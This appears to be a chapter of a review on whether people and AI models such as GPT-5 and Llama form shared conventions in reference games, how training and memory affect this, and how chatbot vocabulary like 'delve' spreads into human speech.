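In an early test in 2024, Hua and Artzi had vision-language models play with simulated human partners, using four photographs. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews that work and reports that models could often find the right photograph even as descriptions got shorter, but were worse at shortening their own descriptions. Accuracy ranged from about 40 percent to nearly perfect, depending on the model. Simulated partners can't show how a real person would respond to the model, and later experiments used real people.

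### Fifty rounds with GPT-5

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, had students play with each other or with GPT-5, and had GPT-5 play with copies of itself. They kept data from 109 students. Each pair saw ten tangrams that looked roughly like human figures. One player, the director, described a marked figure in one message. The other, the matcher, picked a figure, and both found out whether the choice was right. The players swapped roles after every round. Each pair played five blocks of ten rounds, and each figure was the marked one once per block. GPT-5 got the same instructions as the students, plus some about formatting. The researchers didn't tell the students what kind of partner they had.

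| | Two people | Person and GPT-5 | Two copies of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the first block | 81% | 54% | 56% |
| Accuracy in the last block | 93% | About 70% | 99% |
| Words per message at the start | 20 | Between the other two | 58 |
| Words per message at the end | 6 | About 30 | 56 |
| Word overlap at the start | About 0.23 | About 0.23 | Higher than both |
| Word overlap at the end | 0.43 | 0.30 | About twice that of two people |

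Word overlap here compares a description with the pair's previous description of the same figure. It is the number of distinct words the two descriptions share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. For example, "leaping dancer" and "dancer with a flag" share one word out of five, so their overlap is 0.2.

The mixed pairs improved significantly on all three measures, although Jones and colleagues say they failed to form conventions. Their accuracy rose by 16 percentage points, compared with 12 for pairs of people, but this only narrowed the gap from 27 points to 23. Pairs of people eliminated 63 percent of their initial errors, mixed pairs 35 percent, and the copies of GPT-5 nearly all. The mixed pairs were learning slowly, and 50 rounds are too few to tell where they would have stopped improving.

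The copies of GPT-5 also had trouble understanding each other at first, but their accuracy rose from 56 to 86 percent after they had seen each figure once. Jones and colleagues take this as evidence that the copies formed real conventions from what happened in the game, since a model that simply understood its own descriptions should have done well from the start.

GPT-5 may instead succeed by looking up earlier descriptions. Its input includes the earlier rounds and which figure each description turned out to mean. If the director repeats an old description almost word for word, the matcher can find it and choose the figure that went with it. A 56-word description could then identify the figure even if it described it poorly. A person would find this much harder, because few people remember 56 words from ten rounds ago.

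The kind of description also depended on who was playing. Jones and colleagues used a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, to sort the descriptions into analogies such as "the ice skater", geometric descriptions and mixtures of the two. When people played together, 68 percent were analogies and 12 percent were geometric. When copies of GPT-5 played together, only 5 percent were pure analogies, 38 percent were geometric and 57 percent were mixtures. Pairs of one person and GPT-5 fell in between, with 24 percent analogies and 23 percent geometric descriptions. In these pairs, people often proposed a short nickname that GPT-5 didn't use.

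In an exploratory analysis, Jones and colleagues also checked whether directors learned from success. In most combinations of director and matcher, a new description of a figure was more like the previous one if the previous one had worked. They found no significant difference when GPT-5 was describing a figure to a person (p = 0.307). If GPT-5 ignored success, the urn model would represent this as the person's correct choice adding no ball to GPT-5's urn. But success may have had an effect that was too small or too variable to detect.

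The students may have made things worse by sending GPT-5 longer messages than they sent to other people. Writing more is sensible when a partner keeps misunderstanding, but it hinders the shortening that produces a nickname.

### A prompt for human style

Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether GPT-5 just had an awkward way of talking. They told it to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They adjusted the prompt in games between copies of GPT-5 until the messages resembled people's. A description might now start as a leaping dancer with a diamond head, a raised arm and a skinny right leg, and be shortened to "leaping dancer" by the end.

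In this experiment, 39 people played with the new version, 39 with the old one, and 32 pairs of people played together. The new prompt made messages in mixed pairs as short as those between two people and similar in style, with 53 percent analogies and 12 percent geometric descriptions. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the old prompt (p = 0.04) but far below that of two people. Word overlap was also lower than between two people, and not significantly higher than with the old prompt.

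With the new prompt, GPT-5 as director repeated successful descriptions more closely than failed ones, but mixed pairs still did worse than human pairs. Based on the learning rules for conventions, we would expect more improvement, but those rules assume that the hearer knows what was meant once the exchange is over and can use the same word correctly next time. A person who sees the leaping dancer in a different figure has to memorize which figure the words refer to, and the resemblance may mislead her again.

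This is close to Jones and colleagues' own explanation. They suggest that partners need a similar way of interpreting the figures before they can build conventions together. Copies of GPT-5 have this because they share their architecture, training and prompt. With the new prompt, they did very well despite using short messages. That comparison wasn't preregistered, and the researchers had tuned the prompt on such pairs, although for style and length rather than accuracy.

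The explanation is plausible, but Jones and colleagues reached it by elimination. They didn't measure which figures looked alike to GPT-5 or to the students.

In *TRACE*, Bingham (2026) tested the first impressions of six ready-made vision-language models by giving them the first message that human directors had sent about one of twelve tangrams and having them pick the figure. They were right between 15 and 39 percent of the time, compared with 77 to 80 percent for people and about 8 percent for guessing. In a larger set of tangrams, two versions of one model, CLIP, did worse on shapes that people find hard to name, though this accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in the better version's results. These models just compare pictures with text and are much simpler than GPT-5, so the study shows that a system can interpret tangrams very differently from people, but not that GPT-5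 does.

The students didn't necessarily notice the problem. With the new prompt, 59 percent thought GPT-5 was human, which was no different from guessing. With the old prompt, only 12 percent did. Among students who really had a human partner, 84 percent thought their partner was human. People who can't tell whether their partner is human may not think to check whether the partner understands words as they do.

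### Would a stranger have said the same?

If Ana and Ben both call a kettle "the kettle", they haven't necessarily adapted to each other, because almost anyone would use that word. An unusual shared name, such as "the old dragon", would be better evidence that they had. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know how similar their words would have been if they had never met.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, made this comparison for GPT-5. They adapted a tangram game that 42 pairs of people had already played and ran it with 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies. The board showed 20 pieces in various colours, and the partners could exchange several messages before the guesser chose one. Each piece had a two-letter tag so the guesser could report its choice, but neither partner was allowed to mention the tags while describing pieces.

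The copies of GPT-5 succeeded in 95 percent of rounds, and people in almost 100 percent. People described a piece in about 29 words the first time and 15 the second, while GPT-5 went from about 72 words to 69. People also needed fewer turns as the game went on, but GPT-5 needed about two throughout and failed more often in later rounds.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues made artificial conversations by combining rounds from two different pairs. Both rounds had to be about the same target figure and from a similar stage of the game, and the researchers also tried to match their number of turns and whether they had succeeded. Both contributors had therefore talked about the figure before, but not with each other. If people share wording because of their history together, they should share less of it in the artificial conversations.

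Among people, about one in five turns in real pairs contained an expression the partners shared, and the odds of such a turn were nearly seven times as high as in the artificial pairs. For GPT-5, the share was 97.9 percent in real pairs and 98.2 percent in artificial ones. The similar share in artificial pairs suggests that any copy of GPT-5 would have described a given piece in the same words. Without that control, the 97.9 percent would have looked like excellent evidence that the copies had adapted to each other. Similarly, populations of language models appeared to negotiate a name when all the agents already preferred the same one.

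However, GPT-5 could adapt a good deal without changing this measure much, because a turn counts as shared if it contains even one shared expression, and GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 words, compared with 7 for people. If each word had a 6 percent chance of belonging to a shared expression, a 7-word turn would have a 35 percent chance of containing at least one, and a 59-word turn a 97 percent chance. If adaptation doubled the chance for each word to 12 percent, the short turn's chance would rise to 59 percent, but the long turn's only to almost 100 percent. On another measure, which tracked the amount of shared wording over time, real pairs of GPT-5 scored modestly higher than artificial pairs in the middle rounds.

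Wang and colleagues recombined transcripts from finished games rather than putting a model into another pair's game, so they could compare wording but not success. A stronger test would stop a game halfway, give one copy of GPT-5 the history of another pair, and let the game continue. Accuracy should drop if the partners had formed a pact, but barely change if GPT-5 describes the figures the same way to everybody.

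This could also reconcile the study with Jones and colleagues' results. Their copies of GPT-5 clearly used the game's history, or accuracy wouldn't have jumped after the first block. But the history may have helped the matcher learn which figure a description referred to, without changing what the director wrote. That would improve communication between copies without producing a conceptual pact. In Wang and colleagues' game, the matcher would have needed less of this help because colours already separated many pieces. One description began with a lime-green crown, which is easier to find among coloured pieces than a human-like silhouette is among other silhouettes.

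### Why some AI pairs got worse

In a study by Zeng and colleagues, copies of GPT-5.2 did worse the longer they played together. The game used photographs of baskets, which lack obvious names but have visible features such as lids and handles. The director saw 12 baskets in a certain order and described them one by one. The matcher had to find them among 18 and put them in the same order. Partners could chat freely and kept their roles for all four rounds. The study compared all four ways of assigning people and GPT-5.2 to the two roles, using 89 pairs in total.

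Two people started at 80 percent accuracy and ended above 90. Two copies of GPT-5.2 fell from 92 percent to 77. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85 percent and fell by about 15 points per round. When a person described them to GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any other combination and didn't improve.

Some of the model's mistakes had little to do with concepts. It sometimes described baskets in the wrong order or described the wrong basket, which will cause an error even if both partners share the same concepts. In one game, a person objected that the basket had already been placed, and GPT-5.2 replied that in that case it was correct.

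Because Jones and colleagues had found almost perfect accuracy between copies of GPT-5, members of the two teams ran a joint follow-up, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-5.5 each played the basket game with copies of themselves for five rounds. One prompt told the models to be concise but informative, while the other explicitly told them to shorten their descriptions and use only a word or two in later rounds. Each combination of prompt and model played ten games.

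With the general prompt, GPT-5.2 pairs used about 1,250 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs about 710, and neither number dropped much over the rounds. The explicit prompt cut these totals by 63 percent for GPT-5.2 and 76 percent for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 directors started with about five words per basket and ended with fewer than three, such as "bunny red eye". In the last round, all the content words in their descriptions came from the round before, and accuracy was 97.5 percent. GPT-5.2 also shortened its descriptions, but its accuracy in the last round was lower, at 92.5 percent.

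The joint team conclude that the two earlier studies disagreed because of their prompts. This is a convincing explanation for the difference in message length, although the prompts also differed in other ways, such as the format of the answers. It can't fully explain the difference in accuracy. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, pairs of GPT-5 copies reached 99 percent accuracy even though the prompt didn't tell them to be brief. In the joint study, accuracy was high with both prompts.

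Memory is a more plausible explanation. In the original basket study, the model could read everything the partners had written in earlier rounds but could no longer see the pictures from those rounds. It might read that "the dark round one" had worked but be unable to check which basket that was, whereas a person would remember. In Jones and colleagues' game and in the joint study, the earlier pictures stayed in the model's input. The joint team had also corrected their code, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to memory, but the decline in the first study is clearly not inevitable for copies of GPT-5.2.

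Nobody repeated the games between people and GPT-5.2 with these corrections. The steep drop when the model described baskets to people may therefore be due more to that setup than to anything general about people and models.

### An invented vocabulary that worked

People and a model did better together in *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), at least by the researchers' account. Their game used an artificial language for 27 items, each with one of three shapes, one of three colours and an amount from one to three. At first each item had an unrelated invented name, such as "watopo" or "pikuku", so the names didn't show that two items were both green.

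Players studied the names of 15 items and then communicated about them for four rounds of 30 exchanges. The speaker typed a name for the target, and the listener had to pick the target out of four items. Players could change the names during the game. The experiment had 15 pairs of people, 15 people who played with Llama 3 70B, and 15 pairs of Llama agents. The researchers told the people who played with Llama that their partner was human, but by the end six of the 15 no longer believed it.

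Pairs of people improved from 52 percent success in the first round to 80 percent in the last. Pairs of one person and Llama reached 66 percent, well above the 25 percent expected from guessing, and were still improving. Llama pairs coordinated in the first round and then stopped improving.

When players named all 27 items at the end, human pairs used about 23 different names (84 percent), while Llama pairs used about 17 (62 percent). Llama pairs more often gave several items the same name, and their names were longer. In mixed pairs, the length and variety of the names were closer to those of human pairs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that Llama was the more flexible partner, since the vocabulary adapted more to human preferences than to the model's.

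This agreement was about the form of the vocabulary, such as the length of names and how often players reused them. It doesn't show that Llama's concept of blue moved closer to a person's. Some movement towards human habits was also to be expected, since a person did half of the naming in each mixed game.

The result depends on the model. Kouwenhoven (2025) reports in his thesis, *Collaborative meaning-making*, that smaller models had more trouble communicating with each other, and that one of them, OLMo 2 7B, couldn't reliably do better than guessing. He also suggests that the Llama pairs may have found shortcuts, such as using the other items on display to work out what an ambiguous name meant.

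### Do ready-made features explain the difference?

An obvious explanation for the contrast with the tangrams is that Llama received each item's features in words, such as shape 1, the colour green and an amount of 3, rather than as a picture. People saw pictures, but these divided naturally into the same three features. Both partners therefore began with the same quality dimensions and the same values on each, and only had to agree on names. A tangram has no given set of features. One partner may see a dancer and the other a square on top of two triangles, so they have to agree on what they are looking at as well as what to call it.

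This fits the models of convention, in which both partners start with the same items or the same sense of similarity. If the explanation is right, communication readily produces a shared vocabulary when partners already share a set of features, but it produces the features themselves much less readily.

The numbers support it less clearly than one might expect. Mixed pairs actually chose the right item slightly more often with tangrams (about 70 percent) than with the artificial language (66 percent), although there were ten tangrams to choose from and only four items in the other game. We can correct for this by treating success as a mixture of knowing and guessing. If players know the answer with probability k and otherwise guess among n items, their success rate is

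s = k + (1 − k)/n, so k = (s − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n).

For the tangrams, this gives 0.67 for mixed pairs and 0.92 for two people at the end of the game. For the artificial language, it gives 0.55 and 0.73. Mixed pairs did 72 percent as well as human pairs with tangrams and 75 percent as well with the artificial language. These percentages are so close that the two studies hardly conflict. Kouwenhoven and colleagues were impressed that such different partners could communicate at all, while Jones and colleagues were struck by how much worse they communicated than two people did.

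Ready-made features didn't obviously bring mixed pairs closer to the human standard, but other differences between the experiments could have hidden a benefit. Llama 3 70B is older and weaker than GPT-5, and people found the invented words hard to learn. After two rounds of study, they could produce the right name only about 10 percent of the time. Comparing the experiments can't separate these effects.

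The basket game offers another check on this explanation because baskets are easier than tangrams to break down into features. Most people would agree on whether a basket has a lid, so a model should be able to describe baskets to a person without first agreeing on a nickname. When GPT-5.2 described baskets to a person, they started out slightly better than two people did. Their later decline doesn't fit the explanation, but missing pictures and muddled ordering could account for it. The poor start when people described baskets to GPT-5.2 is harder to explain. People's descriptions were short and may have relied on ways of seeing that GPT-5.2 lacked, but the researchers had also switched off its extra reasoning so that it would answer quickly.

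If success depends on a shared way of seeing, two different AI models should also have trouble playing together. Zeng and colleagues tested this in a small addition to their first study. Accuracy for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had fallen to 50 percent by the fourth round, whichever model gave the descriptions. When GPT-5.2 played with Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy started at 25 or 33 percent, depending on which model had which role, and ended at 8 or 63 percent. Pairs of the same model did better, as the explanation predicts, but each combination played only one or two games. Accuracy of 25 percent with ordinary baskets also suggests a more basic problem than different ways of seeing them.

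Sharing a model isn't enough for AI agents to form conventions as people do, either. Bingham describes a 2025 study by Zhao and Conwell in which pairs of AI agents, from five models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, played with tangrams. People's accuracy rose from 78 to 96 percent over six rounds, but the AI pairs didn't form comparable conventions. Those models were older or smaller than the GPT-5 Jones and colleagues used, so a model's ability probably matters as well.

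### What the other explanations leave over

Each rival explanation accounts for part of the evidence. Writing messages takes a model no effort, whereas a person has to type them, which explains why models keep writing long descriptions when nobody tells them not to. Researchers can instead train models to form conventions by rewarding both success and brevity. Differences in prompts explain why the same model can be wordy in one experiment and terse in another. Memory probably explains much of the decline in the first basket study. Differences between generations of models explain why some early systems couldn't manage these games at all. Zeng and colleagues found four rounds with 12 baskets too complex for GPT-4o.

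None of these easily explains the second experiment with tangrams. The model, the pictures and the record of earlier rounds were the same in mixed pairs as between copies of GPT-5, and the prompt had already made the messages short. The copies still understood each other, while the mixed pairs often didn't. People can't search the record as GPT-5 can, but pairs of people did well anyway. In the successful pairs, both partners were of the same kind. The most natural explanation is that such partners see the figures similarly, though they also share habits of asking for help, remembering and guessing.

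The matcher in Jones and colleagues' game couldn't ask questions, which rules out one of those habits and makes the game a hard test for the idea that partners can repair misunderstandings. The free chat in the basket game gave people a better chance to repair them, but those who questioned GPT-5.2 sometimes got a misleading answer and gave up.

The age of the models limits all of these conclusions. People played with Llama 3 70B, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, all released in 2024 or 2025. GPT-5.5 came out in 2026, but it only played with copies of itself. No published study seems to have had people play these games with a model released in 2026. GPT-5.5 was more accurate with short descriptions than GPT-5.2, so the gap in mixed pairs may no longer be as large. But better communication between copies of a model doesn't guarantee better communication with people, as the GPT-5 results showed.

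All four main experiments measured communicative success and some form of label agreement, but the label agreement scores need careful interpretation because they measured different things. In the basket study, only the director described baskets, so word overlap mainly showed how consistently the director spoke. A director could score highly without adopting any of the matcher's words. In Jones and colleagues' game, the roles alternated, so the score combined people repeating themselves with people repeating their partners. Wang and colleagues measured wording shared between partners, and their control could show whether this sharing depended on who the partner was.

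Kouwenhoven and colleagues came closest to testing category agreement, because their players also named 12 items that they hadn't communicated about. But these names were scored against the same player's names for similar items, which measured whether each player extended the vocabulary consistently, not whether the two partners extended it in the same way. The items also had no borderline cases. Each was one of three distinct colours, so players never had to decide whether a shade was green or blue.

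No study tested whether a person and a model playing together agree on what is similar, although the leading explanation for the tangram results concerns that agreement. The two partners could rate how alike the tangrams are before and after a game, as Poncelet-Romaneli and colleagues had pairs of people do. If misunderstandings arise because partners see the figures differently, pairs whose first ratings match better should succeed more often, and errors should be most common for figures that only one partner finds similar. Researchers could also give the same model either the pictures from the artificial language or the written list of features. If the list made that game easy, success should drop when the model has to find the features itself.

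## Training AI systems on success, and who adapts to whom

Whatever GPT-5 learned about its human partners in the tangram games lasted only until the game ended. An AI system can retain information from an exchange in the current conversation, in a stored memory or in its trained weights. Where the information is retained determines how long a convention lasts and who shares it.

### Where a conversation leaves a trace

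Suppose an assistant calls water at 45 degrees hot, and Ana tells it that the water is warm, not hot. If the assistant adapts only in context, it will call that water hot again in the next conversation, which starts with the same weights but without her remark. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, describes agents built on language models as inherently stateless. Ana brings what she learned in earlier conversations to each new one, so any lasting convergence has to come from her, however well the conversations go.

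Developers can add memory to an AI system. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a test for agents that answer questions about buildings, distinguishes short-term memory, which is the history of one session, from long-term memory, which persists across sessions. According to *LycheeMemory V2* (2026), early long-term memory systems stored user facts, preferences and past context outside the model. Such a system could add a note that Ana calls water hot from 47.5 degrees to the model's input whenever she mentions hot water. This would preserve a category boundary as well as a word, if the system writes the note, finds it again and applies it.

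Conventions are awkward to store because they keep changing. A pair may shorten the name of a tangram several times before settling on one. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) points out that memory tests rarely require a model to reconcile many revisions of the same information. Two of the tests it reviews only cover updates across two or three sessions, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a system would remember the latest version of a pact. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) argues that machines would benefit from something like the way people keep track of information when they form pacts, though so far its own system only interprets a person's descriptions and doesn't produce them.

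Training the weights has the most lasting effect, and it can change the model's features, which a stored memory can't. But all users usually share the same weights. If developers trained Ana's private name for a kettle into them, Ben's assistant might start using it too. In the model of Hawkins and colleagues, speakers have separate expectations about a particular partner and about people in general. Stored memory suits expectations about a partner, and trained weights suit those about people in general.

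### Rewarding success and brevity

A model can also learn to form conventions without learning any particular one. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B, a Google model that handles pictures and text, to do this as a speaker. The speaker played simulated reference games with a listener built from the same model. Each game lasted 20 rounds and used four pictures, each of which was the target five times.

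In every round, the speaker produced four candidate descriptions, and the listener guessed a picture from each. The researchers took the shortest description that had worked and paired it with every candidate that was longer or had failed. They then trained the speaker to favour the better description in each pair.

Suppose the target is a photograph of a brown dog on a sofa, and the candidate descriptions have 11, 7, 3 and 1 words. The listener picks the wrong photograph only when given the one-word description, "sofa", because another photograph also shows a sofa. The three-word description is then preferred in three pairs, against the two longer descriptions and against "sofa". If only success counted, the three successful descriptions would each be preferred to "sofa", and each of those pairs would favour the longer description. If only brevity counted, "sofa" would be preferred to the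 other three, so the training would reward a description that failed.

Reusing earlier wording helps because the listener can see the history, even though none of these pairs compares a description with what the speaker said in earlier rounds. Once the listener has learned which photograph "dog on sofa" meant, "brown dog" or even "sofa" may be enough to find it again, so a shorter description has the advantage. A new short description is riskier because nothing in the history links it to the picture.

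The researchers then had people play as listeners, in 126 games with photographs and 120 with tangrams. Over a game with photographs, the trained speaker's messages became 41 percent shorter, while success rose by about 15 percent. With tangrams, messages became 29 percent shorter and success rose by 27 percent. By the last repetition of a picture, people also responded faster to this speaker than to one trained only on success. The success-only speaker was more accurate, but its messages were much longer and grew by another 7 percent during the game. It had learned to repeat descriptions without shortening them. The cost-only speaker, which the researchers tested only with AI listeners, reduced their accuracy with photographs almost to the level of guessing.

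Ordinary training gives a model little of this pressure towards brevity. Vaduguru and colleagues cite earlier findings that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes answers longer. Wang and colleagues report that standard instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lacks the penalty on message length that conventions need to form.

At first, Gemma couldn't produce distinct descriptions for different tangram figures, so the researchers retrained its vision component on descriptions written by people. This fits Jones and colleagues' view that partners need to see the figures similarly before they can build conventions. A speaker with only that retraining didn't form conventions. But the researchers didn't test a speaker that had the original vision and was rewarded for success and brevity, so the study can't separate the effects of the reward and the retrained vision.

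People in these games were always the listeners, and they saw the right answer after each guess, so they could learn the model's names but never propose their own. The model's weights didn't change during play, unlike those of an earlier system by Hawkins and others, which were updated as the game went on. When a new game begins, this model still tends to shorten its descriptions, but it keeps none of the names from earlier games.

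### Learning to shorten from television scripts

People's conversations already contain many examples of this habit. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) collected them from 2,000 television scripts for *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*. They used software to find phrases that refer to the same thing, then picked out cases where a later phrase was shorter. In a scene from *Frasier*, for instance, a character first mentions the Seattle Christmas parade and later calls it "the parade".

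From each case, the model can learn to favour "the parade" at the later mention and the full name at the first mention, when the listener doesn't yet know which parade is meant. The researchers made 11,106 pairs for later mentions and 10,135 for first mentions. They also taught the models to put a special marker before anything already mentioned, which helped them tell later mentions from first ones. They trained Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on tasks that weren't in the training data.

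One task was a text-only reference game. The speaker saw four related words, such as "laundry basket", "cleaning bucket", "kitchen broom" and "dustpan", and had to describe one of them to the listener, GPT-4o mini, without using any of the four. Each word was the target six times.

| Speaker | Characters per message at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma after training | 42.1 | 31.0 |
| Llama after training | 48.4 | 41.6 |
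| People | Not given as a figure | 17.3 |

The trained models also introduced fewer new words as the game went on, and their accuracy rose. The original models didn't shorten their messages over the game or settle on stable wording, the two things that make a convention.

The human figure describes only people who formed conventions. The researchers collected 200 games in which a person described words to an AI listener without knowing it was an AI. They excluded the 35.5 percent of speakers who kept changing their descriptions, many of whom apparently thought the instructions required this. A model that never settles on a name is therefore less unusual than the comparison suggests.

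In the other task, the models completed an assistant's answer in a conversation based on an official document. For example, when a user asks how big an official registered dealer sign has to be, "your sign" is a more natural start to the answer than the full phrase. GPT-4o judged whether the model or the original human answer referred to things more concisely in 481 such cases. Excluding cases it couldn't judge, Gemma was at least as concise as the person in 79.1 percent of cases after training, up from 71.9 percent, and Llama in 75.3 percent, up from 66.0 percent. Nobody checked whether a reader would have understood the shorter phrases, so the task measured brevity but not successful communication. The researchers also included only cases in which the person had shortened the phrase by at least two words.

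Hua and colleagues also tried prompting the models. Messages became both shorter and consistent only when very explicit instructions told the model to take words from its previous message and then stick with them. Those models date from 2024. The more recent GPT-5.5 did well in the basket game when prompted to shorten its descriptions, so newer models may need less training to form conventions on request.

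### Shorter names and the boundaries behind them

Both training studies measured wording and success, but not category boundaries. Vaduguru and colleagues used new pictures in their test games, but they didn't check what else a name from a finished game covered. Hua and colleagues measured how concise and consistent the wording was and whether the listener found the target.

In one of their games, Gemma began by describing a kettle as a metal thing with a handle that you put water in, and by the end called it "the pot". The listener had no trouble, because the other items were a bowl, a butter dish and dishes. But the game gives no evidence on whether the two would both call a saucepan or a teapot "the pot". Rewarding brevity may even make successes less informative about a concept's boundaries, because it favours the loosest word that still singles out the target. Ana's "warm" likewise picked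 out the right glass when one was below 30 degrees and the other above 70.

The training could have changed the models' concepts as well as their wording, since it altered weights throughout the network. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents came to represent pictures very differently from people after learning from each other's success. Vaduguru and colleagues limited such drift by penalizing the model for moving too far from its original version. Human listeners could still understand the trained model, so a change as extreme as treating a telephone as similar to a cabin is unlikely. Smaller changes would go unnoticed unless somebody compared the model's similarity judgments before and after training.

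Researchers could add these tests with little extra work. After a game, the person and the model could each say whether "the pot" applies to pictures of saucepans, teapots and watering cans. If training on success improves category agreement, their answers should match better than those of partners who never played together. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, Ji, Bergey and colleagues found a small effect of this kind between people. After a game, partners' descriptions became more alike even for tangrams they hadn't discussed, if these were similar to the ones they had.

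### Repairing a concept in the open

Partners can ask each other directly about their concepts instead of waiting for a game to expose a difference. Ana could ask her assistant where "hot" begins, hear that it is 42.5 degrees, and reply that she puts it at 47.5. That one exchange would expose a difference that dozens of successful guesses can't. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) proposes a framework for explicitly repairing such differences between people and AI systems.

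In their example, a client asks a designer, who might be a person or an AI system, to make a poster more visually appealing for a five-year-old. The designer thinks of bright colours and cartoons, but the client wanted bold shapes and less text. Both readings fit the request, and if the client replies only that the result is too childish, the designer can't tell whether to change the colours, the pictures or the lettering.

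Subramonyam and colleagues call each partner's interpretation of a concept for the task at hand a frame. A frame includes the relevant attributes, such as colour and amount of text, their preferred values, and how much each attribute matters. It also includes how the attributes depend on each other, which combinations are acceptable, the partner's goal, and a broader setting, such as a birthday party or a children's museum. Attributes and values resemble the dimensions and points of a conceptual space, and an attribute's importance resembles the weight that A and B gave to darkness when they sorted pebbles. The designer and the client may differ in any part of their frames.

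An alignment move is anything a partner does to reveal, change or test part of a frame. A partner can change the information the other has, for example by pointing out that people will see the poster from across a school hallway. A partner can also change how the other reasons, for example by asking the designer to imagine a child looking at the poster. The most direct moves edit the frame itself, for example by putting readability ahead of novelty.

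A game starts with a sign that the frames differ. One partner makes a move, and the other accepts it, rejects it or makes a counterproposal. Both then update their frames and check the result. They stop when the remaining difference no longer matters for the task, which is also the standard for a meeting of minds. The best move depends on how much the partners know about the problem. If the client only feels that something is off, comparing two versions is more useful than a correction. Once the client knows the cartoons are the problem, a direct request is quicker and less likely to spoil parts that were already fine.

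The framework also addresses who has to find the difference, formulate a correction and make sure the partner has understood it. At present, the human user does most of this. Subramonyam and colleagues propose that the system display its frame and start a repair itself when the evidence conflicts.

Subramonyam and colleagues have not tested the framework in an experiment. They developed it from the research literature and more than 200 hours of discussion, then applied it to problems that earlier studies had reported with three AI tools. One tool wrote quiz questions for teachers but had trouble identifying what to focus on. The researchers propose that it show the teacher which features it treats as signs of importance, such as how often a name occurs, so that the teacher can remove the irrelevant ones. They acknowledge that the mismatch they inferred may not have caused the original problem,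 and that their repairs may not be the best ones.

A displayed frame also may not match the process that produces the system's answers. The assistant could announce a boundary of 47.5 degrees and still call water at 45 degrees hot, so Ana would still need to test it on a few glasses near the boundary. People have a similar weakness. Garrod and Anderson's maze players often departed from schemes they had openly agreed on. A system that stored the agreement might keep to it better than the players, but this hasn't been tested.

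### The partner that starts afresh

Agreement can lie closer to one partner's starting point than to the other's. In the washing-up example, Ana moved 15 degrees from her habit of 25 and the assistant moved 10 from its default of 60, so the adjustment looked fairly even.

It looks different if they have this conversation every evening. Suppose a tenth of each evening's change stays with Ana as a new habit, while the assistant forgets everything and starts again from 60. After one evening, her habit is 26.5 degrees. Let r be the share of the change she retains, a the weight she gives to the assistant's figure and b the weight it gives to hers. Each conversation then multiplies the gap between her habit and its default by

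1 − r × a(1 − b) / (1 − ab).

With r = 0.1, a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, this is about 0.957. The gap halves in 16 conversations. After 50, it is under 4 degrees, and Ana's habit is at about 56. The assistant gave her figure as much weight as its own every evening, but nearly all the lasting change was in her habit.

If the assistant also retained a tenth of its changes, their habits would meet at 46 degrees. If it adopted her figure in each conversation (b = 1), her habit wouldn't change, even though the assistant would forget her figure afterwards. A system without memory therefore pulls its partner towards its defaults only when it at least partly keeps to them during the conversation.

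These numbers are invented, and no study has followed people and their AI partners over months in this way. The asymmetry concerns what remains after a game ends. Within a single game, who adapts to whom varies. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that an invented vocabulary shifted more toward human preferences than toward Llama's, while Brennan found that computer users tended to adopt the machine's words.

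### Chatbot words in human speech

Some of this adaptation remains after the conversation ends, at least in word choice. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, had 496 people play a picture game with a chatbot. For each of several things, the chatbot used one of two synonyms chosen at random, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's synonym 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

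The synonym each person saw was chosen at random, so the chatbot clearly caused the difference. The experiment took place in one session, so how long the difference lasts is unknown. People also kept using the chatbot's word for new pictures, so the agreement on labels extended beyond items already discussed. But both synonyms fit those pictures, so the result doesn't show that anyone's boundary between mugs and cups moved.

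Yakura and colleagues also looked for the effect outside the laboratory, in 824,634 podcast episodes of unscripted conversation. To find words typical of ChatGPT, they had it edit texts written by people and counted which words it added. They estimated how often speakers would have used each word without ChatGPT from a mix of other words whose frequency had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

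In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in 44 percent more episodes than expected between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It also rose by about 30 percent in education and business podcasts, but not in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more frequent in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly so. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with imaginary release dates before ChatGPT existed.

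The rise of "delve" didn't last. In the last six months of the data, which end in April 2026, its use in science and technology podcasts was 15 percent below the expected level. By then, the word was well known as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid it. Less well-known signs of AI writing, such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", remained elevated. So people can also move away from AI vocabulary, but they probably have to notice it first.

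Chatbots also gain influence from their position in the network, because millions of people talk to a few models. In a simulation by Yakura and colleagues, a source that never changed its preferred word had much more effect when it was connected to many people than when it was placed at random in the network. The word also reached people who had no direct contact with the source. This resembles how committed minorities overturn conventions, except that a chatbot can do it without intending to.

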